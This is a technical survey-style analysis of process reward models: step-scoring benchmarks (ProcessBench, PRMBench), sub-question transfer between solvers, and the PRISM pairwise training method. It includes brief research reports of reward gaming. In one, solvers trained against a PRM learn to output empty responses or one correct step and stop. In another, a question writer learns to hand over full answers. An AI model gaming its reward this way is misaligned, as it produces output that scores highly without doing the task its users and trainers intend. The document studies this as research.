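PRMBench tests whether a PRM detects nine kinds of fault in a solution, such as redundant steps and inconsistencies. Progress labels led to clearly better results there and on ProcessBench, but when the PRM was used to choose answers, the gain was only nine problems out of 500. The labels also made no difference to how often the PRM scored a correct step above a wrong one in the MATH part of ProcessBench. The F1 score may therefore have improved because the scores are easier to divide at a single threshold, not because the PRM ranks steps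 better.

The progress labels were also made with more rollouts and a second model, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from measuring change. A fairer test would use the extra rollouts to estimate success probability more accurately.

The contrastive labels that Lee and colleagues propose also measure a change, specifically the change in a model's preference for the right answer. A PRM trained on them scored 58.8 on PRMBench and 34.6 on ProcessBench, doing better than the PRM trained on progress labels on one test and slightly worse on the other. Lee and colleagues did not use any of these PRMs to train a solver, so their results do not test the reinforcement learning gains that Setlur and colleagues reported.

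## Whether models rank steps differently or only score them at different levels

Comparisons between steps remove level disagreement but not order disagreement, so their value depends on how often real solvers disagree about order.

Evidence that models score steps at different levels is easy to find. Solvers differ widely in accuracy, and Park and colleagues found that the same PRM overestimated their chances of success by different amounts. It is harder to show that models rank steps differently. Setlur and colleagues found that the best reference model depended on the solver. This could reflect different rankings, but a reference model can also be better because it separates good steps from bad ones more sharply.

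### Sub-questions written for one solver and given to another

Several teams have trained a model to write sub-questions, rewarding it based on a particular solver's answers. They then gave the sub-questions to other solvers, and the results offer some evidence about whether models rank steps differently.

*Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning* (Juneja, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) introduces DaSLaM, an early system of this kind. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model writes sub-questions for a solver, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The solver first attempts the problem, and the LLaMA model reads this attempt before writing the sub-questions. The solver then answers them in turn and tries the original problem again.

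The reward has five parts. They measure whether the final answer is right, whether the sub-questions cover the names and numbers in the problem, whether the solver's answers fit the sub-questions, whether its operations follow the order in a reference solution, and whether its reasoning is closer to that solution than its first attempt was.

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the sub-questions raised the solver's accuracy from 41.6 to 54.5 percent. Juneja and colleagues then tried the same question writer with two LLaMA solvers that were not used in its training. Both improved on AQuA and on all seven branches of the MATH test set. On AQuA, the 13-billion-parameter solver rose from 17.7 to 22.0 percent and the 33-billion-parameter solver from 20.0 to 26.8 percent. Useful sub-questions therefore transferred to some extent, although the question writer also received each new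 solver's first attempt as input and could adapt its questions to it.

In *One More Question is Enough*, Wang, Sabanis and colleagues (2025) trained Expert Question Decomposition (EQD), a model that writes sub-questions for finance problems. They wanted the sub-questions to match the "latent preferences" of the answering model, meaning that the sub-questions should make that model more likely to answer correctly. Both models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In training, the answering model tried each problem with and without the sub-questions, and the reward depended on both results.

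| Without sub-questions | With sub-questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | +2 |
| right | right | +1 |
| wrong | wrong | −1 |
| right | wrong | −2 |

A right answer with the sub-questions earns 3 points more than a wrong one, whether Llama's answer without them is right or wrong. If Q is Llama's chance of success with the sub-questions, the expected reward is 3Q − 1 when its unaided answer is wrong and 3Q − 2 when it is right. For a given problem, the reward therefore ranks sub-questions by Q. A solver whose success probabilities put them in a different order would train the question writer towards different questions.

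Wang and colleagues gave the finished questions to six models, on four sets of financial problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Answering model | Without EQD | With EQD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1 | 57.0 | +3.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 47.1 | 57.6 | +10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.4 | +2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9 | 68.5 | +0.6 |
| FinMA, a finance model | 17.4 | 16.4 | −1.0 |
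| o3-mini | 67.9 | 59.1 | −8.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini were equally accurate without help, but the questions barely changed Claude's accuracy and clearly lowered o3-mini's. Overall ability cannot explain this difference. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to o3-mini itself, citing OpenAI's advice that the model works best with simple prompts. More than half of the total drop came from one set, in which many problems only require finding a number in a news article.

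However, this table compares having sub-questions with having none. A model that does worse with any added text could produce the same result without ranking the sub-questions differently from other models. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is more informative because three answering models receive sub-questions from several question writers. The next table shows their accuracy in percent.

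| Answering model | Test set | No sub-questions | Written by GPT-3.5 | Written by GPT-4o | Written by EQD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | FinQA | 47.2 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | FinQA | 28.4 | 31.2 | 51.4 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o | FinQA | 58.2 | 55.8 | 49.8 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAT-QA | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | TAT-QA | 47.2 | 46.5 | 52.6 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | TAT-QA | 59.1 | 54.4 | 50.9 | 63.2 |

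EQD's questions worked best for all three models on both datasets, though only by 0.1 points for GPT-3.5 on TAT-QA. The other two question writers ranked in opposite orders for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, because each model did better with the other's questions than with its own. The gap was 20.2 points on FinQA and 6.1 on TAT-QA for GPT-3.5, and 6.0 and 3.5 points for GPT-4o. If the runs are treated as independent, GPT-4o's gap on TAT-QA is about two standard errors and the other three gaps are larger. Llama did better with GPT-4o's questions than with GPT-3.5's, but that difference could be due to chance.

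This is the clearest sign in these studies that models rank differently, but the rankings are of whole lists of questions. GPT-4o wrote an average of 7.3 questions per problem and EQD only 1.2, so list length may explain much of the reversal. GPT-3.5's very low unaided score on FinQA may also be partly due to answers in the wrong form.

Average accuracy can also reverse between two solvers even if they rank the questions the same way on every problem. Suppose both solvers are more accurate with list X on problem 1 and with list Y on problem 2. If the choice of list affects one solver's accuracy more on problem 1 and the other's more on problem 2, their averages will favour different lists. Only results for individual problems can rule this out.

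Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, used sub-questions to train solvers. Their method, A²D, first trains a model to write sub-questions, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the answering model. The writer's reward is 1 if the sub-questions have the right format and at least one of several attempts reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise. As with Setlur and colleagues' reference model, which also makes several attempts, the extra attempts don't change how the sub-questions rank.

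The question writer then produced sub-questions for the training problems of four solvers. Each solver used them only on problems where its success rate was low, and learned to write the successful solutions without seeing the sub-questions. On eight mathematics tests, the average gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was 3.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, which had served as the answering model. It was 1.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.7 for Llama-3.1-8B.

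The original answering model could have gained most because the models rank sub-questions differently, but also because solvers differ in how much they can learn from any sub-question. EQD does not show the same pattern, since GPT-3.5 gained far more than Llama. Chen and colleagues conclude that the question writer does not need separate training for each solver. Their results show that its questions can help other solvers, but don't show whether questions made for those solvers would help more.

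Agreement between solvers also depends on the kind of question. For a problem about students in two clubs, the A²D question writer produced questions about how to apply set theory and how to turn the given conditions into equations. Hints this general may suit many solvers. When Chen and colleagues removed the format check and based the reward on a single attempt, the question writer instead produced a full solution, including the final answer. A full solution would help almost any solver, so a reward for success can produce agreement between solvers because the question writer is trained to give away the answer.

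A crossover experiment would be more informative than any of these transfers. Researchers would train a separate question writer with each of two solvers, then give both solvers both sets of questions and compare the results problem by problem. If, on the same problems, each solver did better with the questions made for it, that would be strong evidence that the solvers rank steps differently. None of the three studies includes this comparison in its main experiments.

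Some rewards for sub-questions can't show whether models would rank them differently. *SubSearch* (Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, 2026) trains a model that answers questions with a search engine. It scores sub-questions by how similar each one's text is to the documents found, and by how well a group of them covers the original question without overlapping. The same sub-questions and documents get the same score whichever model has to use them.

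### A PRM's own preferences

Poor results with a new solver are weak evidence of order disagreement, since the PRM may just misjudge that solver's writing. Liu and colleagues paired seven PRMs with solvers from the Llama and Qwen families and concluded that PRMs generalise poorly between solvers. But mostly the same PRMs worked well for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Search with the larger Skywork PRM and the two Qwen PRMs improved with more computation for both solvers, while the older PRMs remained poor for both. PRMs that were better at finding errors also tended to give better search results. Differences in PRM quality explain much of these results without any order disagreement between the solvers.

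Liu and colleagues also found a difference in preferred response length that clearly came from the PRMs. Two RLHFlow PRMs started from the same Llama model, but one was trained on solutions from a Mistral-based solver and the other on solutions from a DeepSeek-based solver. The DeepSeek solutions were longer, averaging 58.4 tokens (words or parts of words) per step, compared with 46.6 for the Mistral solutions. With the same solver and search budget, using the PRM trained on DeepSeek solutions led to nearly twice as much text as using the other PRM. In one example, the PRM trained on Mistral solutions gave high scores to short responses, and the search reached a wrong answer.

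Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code for *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026). Both PRMs started from Qwen2.5-72B and were used to choose among code solutions by three solvers. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the mathematics PRM did better for all three solvers, by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points. Which PRM did better depended on the solver in only one of the four problem sets, where the mathematics PRM led by 0.4 points for one solver and the code PRM led by 1.3 and 3.4 points for the others. However, all three solvers were Qwen models, which may have made their results more likely to agree.

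The same study measured whether the PRMs preferred solutions with similar patterns of reasoning. For each solution, the researchers estimated how strongly each weight in a reference model affected its output, then compared these estimates between solutions. The similarity between mathematics and code solutions was 26.75 without selection and 30.95 when the PRMs had chosen both sets. One pattern that the PRMs scored higher was reconsidering an earlier step.

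Chen and colleagues interpret this as a preference for certain reasoning patterns. Another possibility is that correct solutions resemble one another more than incorrect ones do, so any method that is good at selecting correct solutions would raise the similarity. The test also used solutions from only one solver, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so it provides no evidence that a pattern helps one solver and hinders another.

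A researcher could separate the two explanations by rewriting a step in another style without changing its content, then measuring both the PRM's score and the solver's success rate. If only the score changes, the PRM's scoring is biased by style. If the success rate changes too, the style affects the solver, which may continue more reliably from text that resembles its own.

### Counting reversals directly

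The most direct test of order disagreement does not need a PRM:

1. Researchers choose a set of prefixes and two possible next steps after each. The steps should come from several solvers, so that one solver's style doesn't dominate.
2. Each solver under test generates many rollouts from both steps, and the researchers count the right answers.
3. For every pair of solvers, the researchers count reversals, where one solver succeeds more often after step a and the other after step b.
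4. They repeat the rollouts with the same solvers and count how often each solver disagrees with its own earlier order.

The last stage measures sampling noise. Suppose two solvers have the same chances of success, 0.60 after step a and 0.55 after step b. With eight rollouts per step, they will appear to rank a and b in opposite orders about 31 percent of the time. Comparing a solver with itself would give the same rate, so only reversals above that rate would be evidence that two solvers rank the steps differently.

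More rollouts reduce the noise, but close pairs need many of them. A gap between 0.60 and 0.55 reaches two standard errors only with about 780 rollouts per step. With 64 rollouts per step, the gap between Solver C's chances of 0.30 and 0.50 is about 2.4 standard errors. A test with 200 pairs, three solvers and 64 rollouts per step would need 76,800 rollouts, and the repeat would double this. Any pair picked out because it looks like a reversal also needs fresh rollouts, since the most striking differences are often partly due to luck.

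As well as counting reversals, researchers should measure how much a solver loses by taking the step that is better for another solver, because a reversal between two nearly equal steps does little harm. In the coin problem, C loses 0.20 by following S's choice. If its chances had been 0.49 and 0.50, the order would still be reversed but the loss would be only 0.01.

None of the studies of sub-questions or PRMs described above reports this test, though others may have run it. Suitable data are not hard to produce. The yes-or-no labels that Xie and colleagues obtained from seven solvers are too coarse to show reversals, but the underlying rollout counts could show them if the steps follow the same prefixes.

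### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to collect comparisons separately for each solver. Engineers run rollouts from both steps in each pair with the solver that will use the PRM, then train the PRM on the resulting order. With 10,000 pairs and 16 rollouts per step, this takes 320,000 rollouts for every solver. Liu and colleagues consider training a PRM for each solver compute-intensive. Solvers that show few harmful reversals in a direct test could share a PRM.

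Adapting a question writer can take much less compute. For EQD, Wang and colleagues trained 22 million added parameters, about 0.27 percent of the model's size. The version they selected had been trained on about 1,600 problems in the reinforcement learning stage, which took around four hours on one A100 graphics processor. It took less compute partly because the reward was based on a single answer produced with the sub-questions. That reward is too noisy to rank two particular sub-questions, but it can still guide training over many problems.

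Another remedy is to give the PRM information about the solver, so that its score becomes r(s, a, M). To change the ranking, this information must change the scores of candidate steps by different amounts, because an equal change to every candidate after the same prefix leaves their order the same.

A record of overall accuracy may therefore not be enough. If W and C each choose sub-questions A and B equally often, their average chances of success are 0.36 and 0.40, but W should choose A and C should choose B. The PRM would need information showing that C is better at programming than at algebra. Its training data would also have to include several solvers, identified by name or by past work, whose abilities differ enough to show how ability affects the value of different steps.

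DaSLaM offers some evidence for this approach because its question writer is given the solver's first attempt. With text-davinci-003 as the solver, DaSLaM beat step-by-step prompting by an average of 8.4 percentage points on the eight mathematics sets, compared with 4.9 for a version that did not use the attempt. But the attempt also contains the solver's mistakes on that problem, so the extra gain may not come from information about the solver's general abilities. The method also requires a complete first attempt at every problem.

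Reinforcement learning changes the solver, so a comparison that was right before training may be wrong afterwards. One remedy is to retrain the PRM before each round, as Choudhury did. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) describes a setting where retraining is unnecessary. The solver's reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the original solver, so engineers can compute the correct step rewards from the original solver's rollouts.

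The order of steps also stays the same in this setting if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ideal trained solver makes every right solution more likely relative to every wrong one by the same factor, e^η, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. If Q is the original solver's success probability after a step and Q* is the trained solver's, then

Q*/(1 − Q*) = e^η · Q/(1 − Q).

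Training therefore adds η to the log-odds after every step. The old and new solvers differ in level, and this difference cancels when steps are compared. With η = 2, C's chance after A rises from 0.30 to 0.76 and its chance after B rises from 0.50 to 0.88, so B is still better.

This result assumes that training can adjust the probability of each solution separately. In practice, training on some problems changes a solver's skills on others. If C became much better at algebra but not at programming, A could overtake B and the old comparisons would be wrong. Engineers can check for this by running fresh rollouts on a sample of old pairs. With 200 pairs and 64 rollouts per step, each check takes 25,600 rollouts, far fewer than would be needed to collect 10,000 new pairs after every update.

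## How reliable step scores are, and whether training on comparisons helps

Two public benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, test how well process reward models (PRMs) distinguish correct steps from wrong ones. Results on PRMBench suggest that several PRMs score far too many wrong steps as correct. PRISM, a 2026 training method, is meant to correct this by training on comparisons.

### ProcessBench and PRMBench

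Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems for *ProcessBench*, ranging from grade-school exercises to Olympiad questions. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers dropped about 30 percent of solutions because no three of the five experts agreed, so the remaining cases are probably the clearer ones.

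The task stops at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. For example, if a solver writes x = 2 when x is 3, its next line may follow logically from the wrong value.

The annotations also include solutions that reached the right answer despite a wrong step. These made up 3.5 percent of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, the grade-school set, and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

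In the original tests, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest F1 score, 87.9, while the best PRM reached 56.5. Much stronger general models have appeared since, so the highest score is probably above 87.9 now. PRMs have improved less. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered data, reached 73.5 in 2025, and a 2026 version trained further with PRISM scored about 72.

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o alter correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce eight kinds of error, such as contradictions, missing conditions and circular reasoning. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. A ninth category contains only correct solutions, to test whether a PRM accepts different routes to the same answer. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved more than 92 percent of the changes.

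The overall PRMBench score is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. People scored 83.8, and the best model in the original tests, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8. The best 7-billion-parameter PRM trained with PRISM reached 68.2 in 2026. However, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes PRMs trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench tests because the benchmark comes from the same data. PRISM also uses PRM800K for training, so its PRM may have been trained on the correct versions of some test solutions.

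PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors, although they don't make a solution incorrect. According to the benchmark's statistics, redundant and circular steps make up more than a quarter of its wrong steps. The PRMs that Song and colleagues tested averaged 50.5 on redundancy, compared with 61.5 on statements that contradict known facts. A PRM that scores only correctness should accept a redundant step, so part of its low score on redundancy reflects a difference in what step scores are meant to measure.

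Neither benchmark tests whether a score is right for a given solver, because no model continues from the steps and each label is the same for every solver. A PRM could therefore score perfectly on both benchmarks and still not help choose between sub-questions A and B in the coin problem.

### A PRM trained without labels

Good results on these benchmarks don't guarantee a more useful PRM. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* illustrates this with a PRM trained without step labels or known answers. The method takes a solution and a guess j at the position of its first wrong step. It writes a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after step j, then measures how probable a language model finds these signs:

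score(j) = log p⁻(j) + the sum of log p⁺(t) over all steps t before j.

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus sign. The language model scores about 13 solutions in one sequence, so the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. But a batch may then get a high score just for having the same verdict on every solution, so the method penalises batches in which nearly all verdicts are "first step wrong" or "no error". Reinforcement learning then trains a PRM to choose positions with high joint scores.

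The resulting unsupervised PRM averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same 14-billion-parameter model judging solutions one at a time and 73.5 for the Qwen team's PRM. When choosing among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the unsupervised PRM was right on 60.1 percent of problems, averaged over three test sets. Nine supervised PRMs scored between 60.0 and 60.8 percent. The Qwen team's PRM scored 60.6, only half a point above the unsupervised PRM, despite its 25-point lead on ProcessBench.

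The PRMs differed more when *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used them as rewards for training solvers. With a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions, solvers learned to write empty or nearly empty responses, which that PRM scored highly. With the unsupervised PRM, two mathematics solvers finished training without such a collapse. A third, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to write one correct opening step and stop, which earned a score of 0.99 in one example. The reward did not require the solver to finish, and the step contained no error, so the high score was not a false positive.

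To find the cause of the difference, the researchers trained another PRM in the ordinary supervised way, but on labels from the unsupervised PRM. The solver stopped giving empty responses and wrote its whole solution as a single long step. This suggests that the kind of failure depends more on the labels than on the training procedure.

### Too much credit for wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It reports the following results on PRMBench, in percent except for the last column.

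| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 | 65.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 60.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 82.9 | 58.2 | 66.8 |

Qwen-PRM-7B, the Qwen team's filtered PRM, accepts 69 percent of wrong steps. GenPRM-7B is instead too strict and rejects nearly half of the correct ones. PRMs therefore often give too much credit, but not all of them do. The rates also depend on the score a step needs to count as accepted, and some of the accepted steps counted as wrong are only redundant.

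In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared rewards with both the final answer and the reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write several solutions to each of a set of mathematics and coding problems. Human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers and by running code, judged how valid the steps were. The researchers then scored the solutions with two PRMs and an ordinary outcome reward.

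The rewards correlated much more strongly with whether the final answer was correct than with whether the reasoning was valid. Solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning scored about as high as sound ones. Mostly sound solutions with wrong answers scored almost as low as thoroughly bad ones.

This follows from the definition of the outcome reward, but it is more surprising for the PRMs, since one of them was trained on the human step labels in PRM800K. If a PRM is judging whether every step is correct, a single late mistake should lower the score, so low scores for mostly sound solutions with wrong answers are easier to defend than high scores for flawed solutions with right answers. These high scores matter most on problems like those in Omni-MATH, where about half of the right answers came with a wrong step.

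### How PRISM trains on comparisons

Agrawal and colleagues trace the excess credit partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1 percent of step labels are positive but only 14.2 percent of solutions are correct throughout, because a flawed solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error. The usual training loss treats each step separately, and they argue that a PRM trained this way learns to accept too many steps.

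Their method, PRISM, continues the training of an existing PRM in three stages:

1. The researchers form pairs of a correct and a wrong next step after the same prefix, using the existing labels in PRM800K. This gives about 26,000 pairs.
2. They add pairs in which the wrong step is a later step from the same solution, moved forward to a point where it doesn't yet belong. The total rises to about 220,000 pairs without any new human labels.
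3. They train the PRM on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, starting with pairs whose scores are far apart and moving to closer ones. This ordering is the curriculum.

The curriculum also discards the many pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step above the correct one, on the grounds that they are too difficult to learn from reliably. About 12,000 of the original pairs and 132,000 of the enlarged set remain. If the filter uses the PRM's scores from before this training, the PRM already ranks the remaining pairs correctly. Training on them would mainly widen the gaps between correct and wrong steps, and would correct wrong rankings only indirectly, if at all.

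### Comparison, balance or strictness

The main ablation starts from Qwen-PRM-7B and measures performance on PRMBench. The middle two columns are percentages. "Pointwise" means the loss treats each step separately.

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
| 12,000 pairs, pairwise | 61.1 | 7.1 | 67.0 |
| 12,000 pairs, pairwise with curriculum | 60.6 | 7.2 | 67.3 |
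| 132,000 pairs, pointwise | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| 132,000 pairs, pairwise with curriculum (PRISM) | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

Every pair contains one correct step and one wrong step, so pairwise training also balances the data. A separate test helps distinguish the effect of this balance from that of the comparison loss by using the same pairs for pointwise and pairwise training. Pointwise training lowered the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3 to 67.3 percent, and pairwise training lowered it to 61.8 percent. Balanced data and other effects of the extra training therefore account for about 2 percentage points of the fall, and the comparison loss accounts for another 5.5.

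There is a reason to expect balance to matter less than the paper's argument suggests. If 73.1 percent of the training steps are correct, an ideal classifier's log-odds are higher than they would be with balanced data by

log(0.731/0.269) = 1.0.

Balancing the training data has the same effect as raising the acceptance threshold from 0.5 to about 0.73, because it changes the log-odds of every step by the same amount. This is true as long as balancing doesn't change which kinds of correct and wrong steps appear. The classifier becomes stricter but ranks steps in the same order, so an engineer could get the same result by moving the threshold, without retraining.

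With the larger set, the gap between pointwise and pairwise training grows to about 20 points. The curriculum is probably not the main cause, since it added only about half a point with the smaller set. But the paper has no result for pairwise training on the larger set without a curriculum, so we can't confirm this from the table.

Much of the fall from 60.6 to 47.1 percent may also come from greater strictness. The added pairs raised the overall PRMBench score by only 0.7 points, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 7.2 to 12.7 percent. Correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones in the benchmark. PRISM catches about 2,900 more wrong steps than the original PRM, but it also rejects about twice that number of additional correct ones. It therefore makes more mistakes in total, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong step is worse than rejecting a correct one.

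Agrawal and colleagues also compared the PRMs at many thresholds, and PRISM had a better trade-off between the two kinds of error than the original PRM, so strictness alone doesn't explain the difference. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the added data. Comparing pairwise and pointwise training at thresholds that reject the same share of correct steps would separate them.

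The paper also gives a proof that pairwise training produces fewer false positives at any fixed acceptance rate for correct steps. The proof assumes that pairwise training raises every correct step's score and lowers every wrong step's score by the same amount, which is nearly the conclusion itself. If this were true, the PRM would accept at least as many correct steps at a fixed threshold as it does after pointwise training. In the ablation it accepted fewer, 87.3 percent compared with 94.0 percent after pointwise training.

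The results are less favourable on ProcessBench, which uses errors that models made naturally. The next table compares the original PRM with the PRM after three rounds of the curriculum. All figures except F1 are percentages. The paper's table appears to have two Omni-MATH columns in the wrong order, so they are swapped here.

| Test set | First error found, before | After | Faultless solutions accepted, before | After | F1, before | After |
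|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0 | 73.4 | 96.4 | 93.8 | 81.8 | 82.4 |
| MATH | 67.0 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6 | 58.5 | 85.5 | 72.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.8 | 57.8 | 83.4 | 72.6 | 66.1 | 64.8 |

PRISM found more errors on all four sets, but it also rejected more error-free solutions, and F1 rose only on the easiest set. The gain on PRMBench thus did not extend to harder problems with naturally occurring errors.

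Another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, also caught more errors and rejected more correct steps during PRISM training. The share of wrong steps it accepted fell from 78.8 to 61.7 percent, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.2 to 13.6 percent. Changing the boundaries between curriculum rounds had little effect on Qwen-PRM-7B's results.

### Correct later steps used as wrong ones

In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a solver writes the final root of a quadratic equation before the intermediate simplifications. The root may be correct, but they treat it as an invalid next step because it comes too early. Later steps make difficult negative examples because they are about the same problem and are often correct in themselves.

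Whether such a step is wrong depends on what the score should measure. If each step must follow from the prefix by one simple move, a jump to the root fails. If a step only has to follow from what is already known, the jump may be valid, and a strong solver may well be able to make it. If the score should measure the probability of success, the label is often backwards, because a solver that has already written the right root is very likely to give the right answer. Training on these pairs could therefore teach a PRM the usual order of a written solution and lead it to reject sound shortcuts.

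*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds pairs that avoid this problem. Each step states the facts it uses, the rule it applies and its conclusion, and it counts as valid if the conclusion can be derived from the prefix. The method takes a verified chain of steps, inserts an error at a chosen point and recomputes the later steps so that they follow from the error. Both versions share every step before that point. The inserted step is wrong because its conclusion doesn't follow from the prefix, regardless of its position in the solution. The method requires formal rules, which most written mathematics lacks.

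The PRMBench categories give limited evidence of what PRISM learned. Its score for detecting circular reasoning rose the most, from 55.0 to 66.0, while its score for detecting contradictions between steps barely changed, from 67.4 to 67.5. This is consistent with the PRM having learned about the order of steps. But training on the 12,000 original pairs had already raised the circular-reasoning score to 63.2, so the method's later steps can't explain most of that gain. A direct test would give the PRM valid shortcuts and check whether it rejects them more often after training.

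### A ceiling on best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues justify a stricter PRM with a calculation about best-of-N. Suppose each solution is right with probability p, and the PRM either accepts or rejects it as a whole. Let a be the share of wrong solutions it accepts and b the share of right solutions it rejects. With many samples, the PRM will almost certainly accept at least one. If the system picks one of the accepted solutions at random, its chance of being right approaches

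p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a].

When the PRM rejects no right solutions, b is 0 and this becomes

p / [p + (1 − p)a].

For p = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.46 if a is 0.5 and 0.68 if a is 0.2. More samples don't raise it, because they add right and wrong accepted solutions in the same proportions.

The paper concludes that false positives limit accuracy while false negatives only slow the search. Its proof for false negatives assumes that the PRM never accepts a wrong solution. If it accepts any, rejecting correct solutions also lowers the maximum accuracy. For example, if 30% of solutions are correct and the PRM accepts 20% of the wrong ones, rejecting half of the correct ones lowers the maximum accuracy from 68% to 52%.

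The rates in the formula apply to whole solutions, so the step rates from PRMBench can't go into it directly. An invented example shows how they might carry over. Suppose every solution has ten steps, the PRM accepts a solution only if it accepts every step, and its errors on different steps are independent. If each wrong solution contains one wrong step and p is 0.3, the PRMBench acceptance rates give a ceiling of 0.37 for the original PRM and 0.44 for PRISM. With three wrong steps per wrong solution, the ceilings are 0.53 and 0.73. PRISM has the higher ceiling in both cases, but it would accept only 26 percent of right solutions, versus 62 percent for the original PRM, so it would need more samples to approach its ceiling.

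The formula also assumes that samples are independent and that the PRM's error rates are the same for all of them. Real PRMs give graded scores, and best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether the highest-scoring solutions are correct, and could be above or below the ceiling calculated from a single threshold.

The ceiling also doesn't apply to systems that count votes. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, then out of 100 samples the PRM accepts about 30 right solutions and 35 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted solutions is right 46 percent of the time. But if the wrong solutions are spread over several answers, the right answer still gets the most votes, and with enough samples it will almost always win.

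### Results in search and training

This difference matters because Agrawal and colleagues used voting in their search experiments, adding up the PRM's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. Compared with the original PRM, PRISM improved accuracy by up to 33 percent in best-of-N and up to 22 percent in beam search. The gains appeared in both mathematics and coding, and were especially large when the solutions came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which belongs to a different model family than the PRM.

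These results are better evidence for PRISM than the ceiling is, though the MATH500 tests used only 100 problems. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from training on comparisons, because they compare the complete method with the original PRM and include no search test of the pointwise version trained on the same data.

The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen solver using each PRM as the reward. The table shows the solver's accuracy in percent after training.

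| Test set | Original PRM as reward | PRISM as reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AMC | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| GSM8K | 31.2 | 42.5 |
| MATH500 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| Minerva | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Accuracy rose substantially on GSM8K but by only eight problems out of 500 on MATH500, and it fell slightly on two of the harder sets. The paper gives no results for the solver before training, or after training on final answers alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether either PRM was a useful reward.

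## Which uses need an absolute score

A solver choosing between next steps after the same prefix needs only their order, so a PRM trained on comparisons is enough if the comparisons suit that solver. Setting a sampling budget requires an absolute score, because the formula for the number of attempts uses a success probability. Beam search and reinforcement learning fall between these two cases.

### Beam search

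Beam search compares steps after different prefixes whenever it keeps more than one partial solution. Suppose the solver's chances of success are 0.30 and 0.20 after two candidate steps that extend one partial solution, and 0.90 and 0.80 after two that extend another. A search that keeps two candidates should keep both extensions of the second solution. Same-prefix pairs record only that the 0.30 step is better than the 0.20 step and the 0.90 step is better than the 0.80 step, so a PRM can fit both pairs perfectly and still score the 0.30 step above the 0.80 step.

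An early experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, shows how much this can matter. Their tree search gave each step a value between −1 and 1, depending on whether attempts that passed through it reached right or wrong answers. They added a small value model to a 7-billion-parameter solver and trained it with two losses. The value loss is the squared difference between the model's prediction v and the value from the search. The margin loss applies to two steps after the same prefix:

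max(0, γ − [v(better step) − v(worse step)]).

This loss is zero once the better step scores at least γ higher than the worse one. It therefore constrains the order of the two scores and the minimum gap between them, but does not determine the scores themselves.

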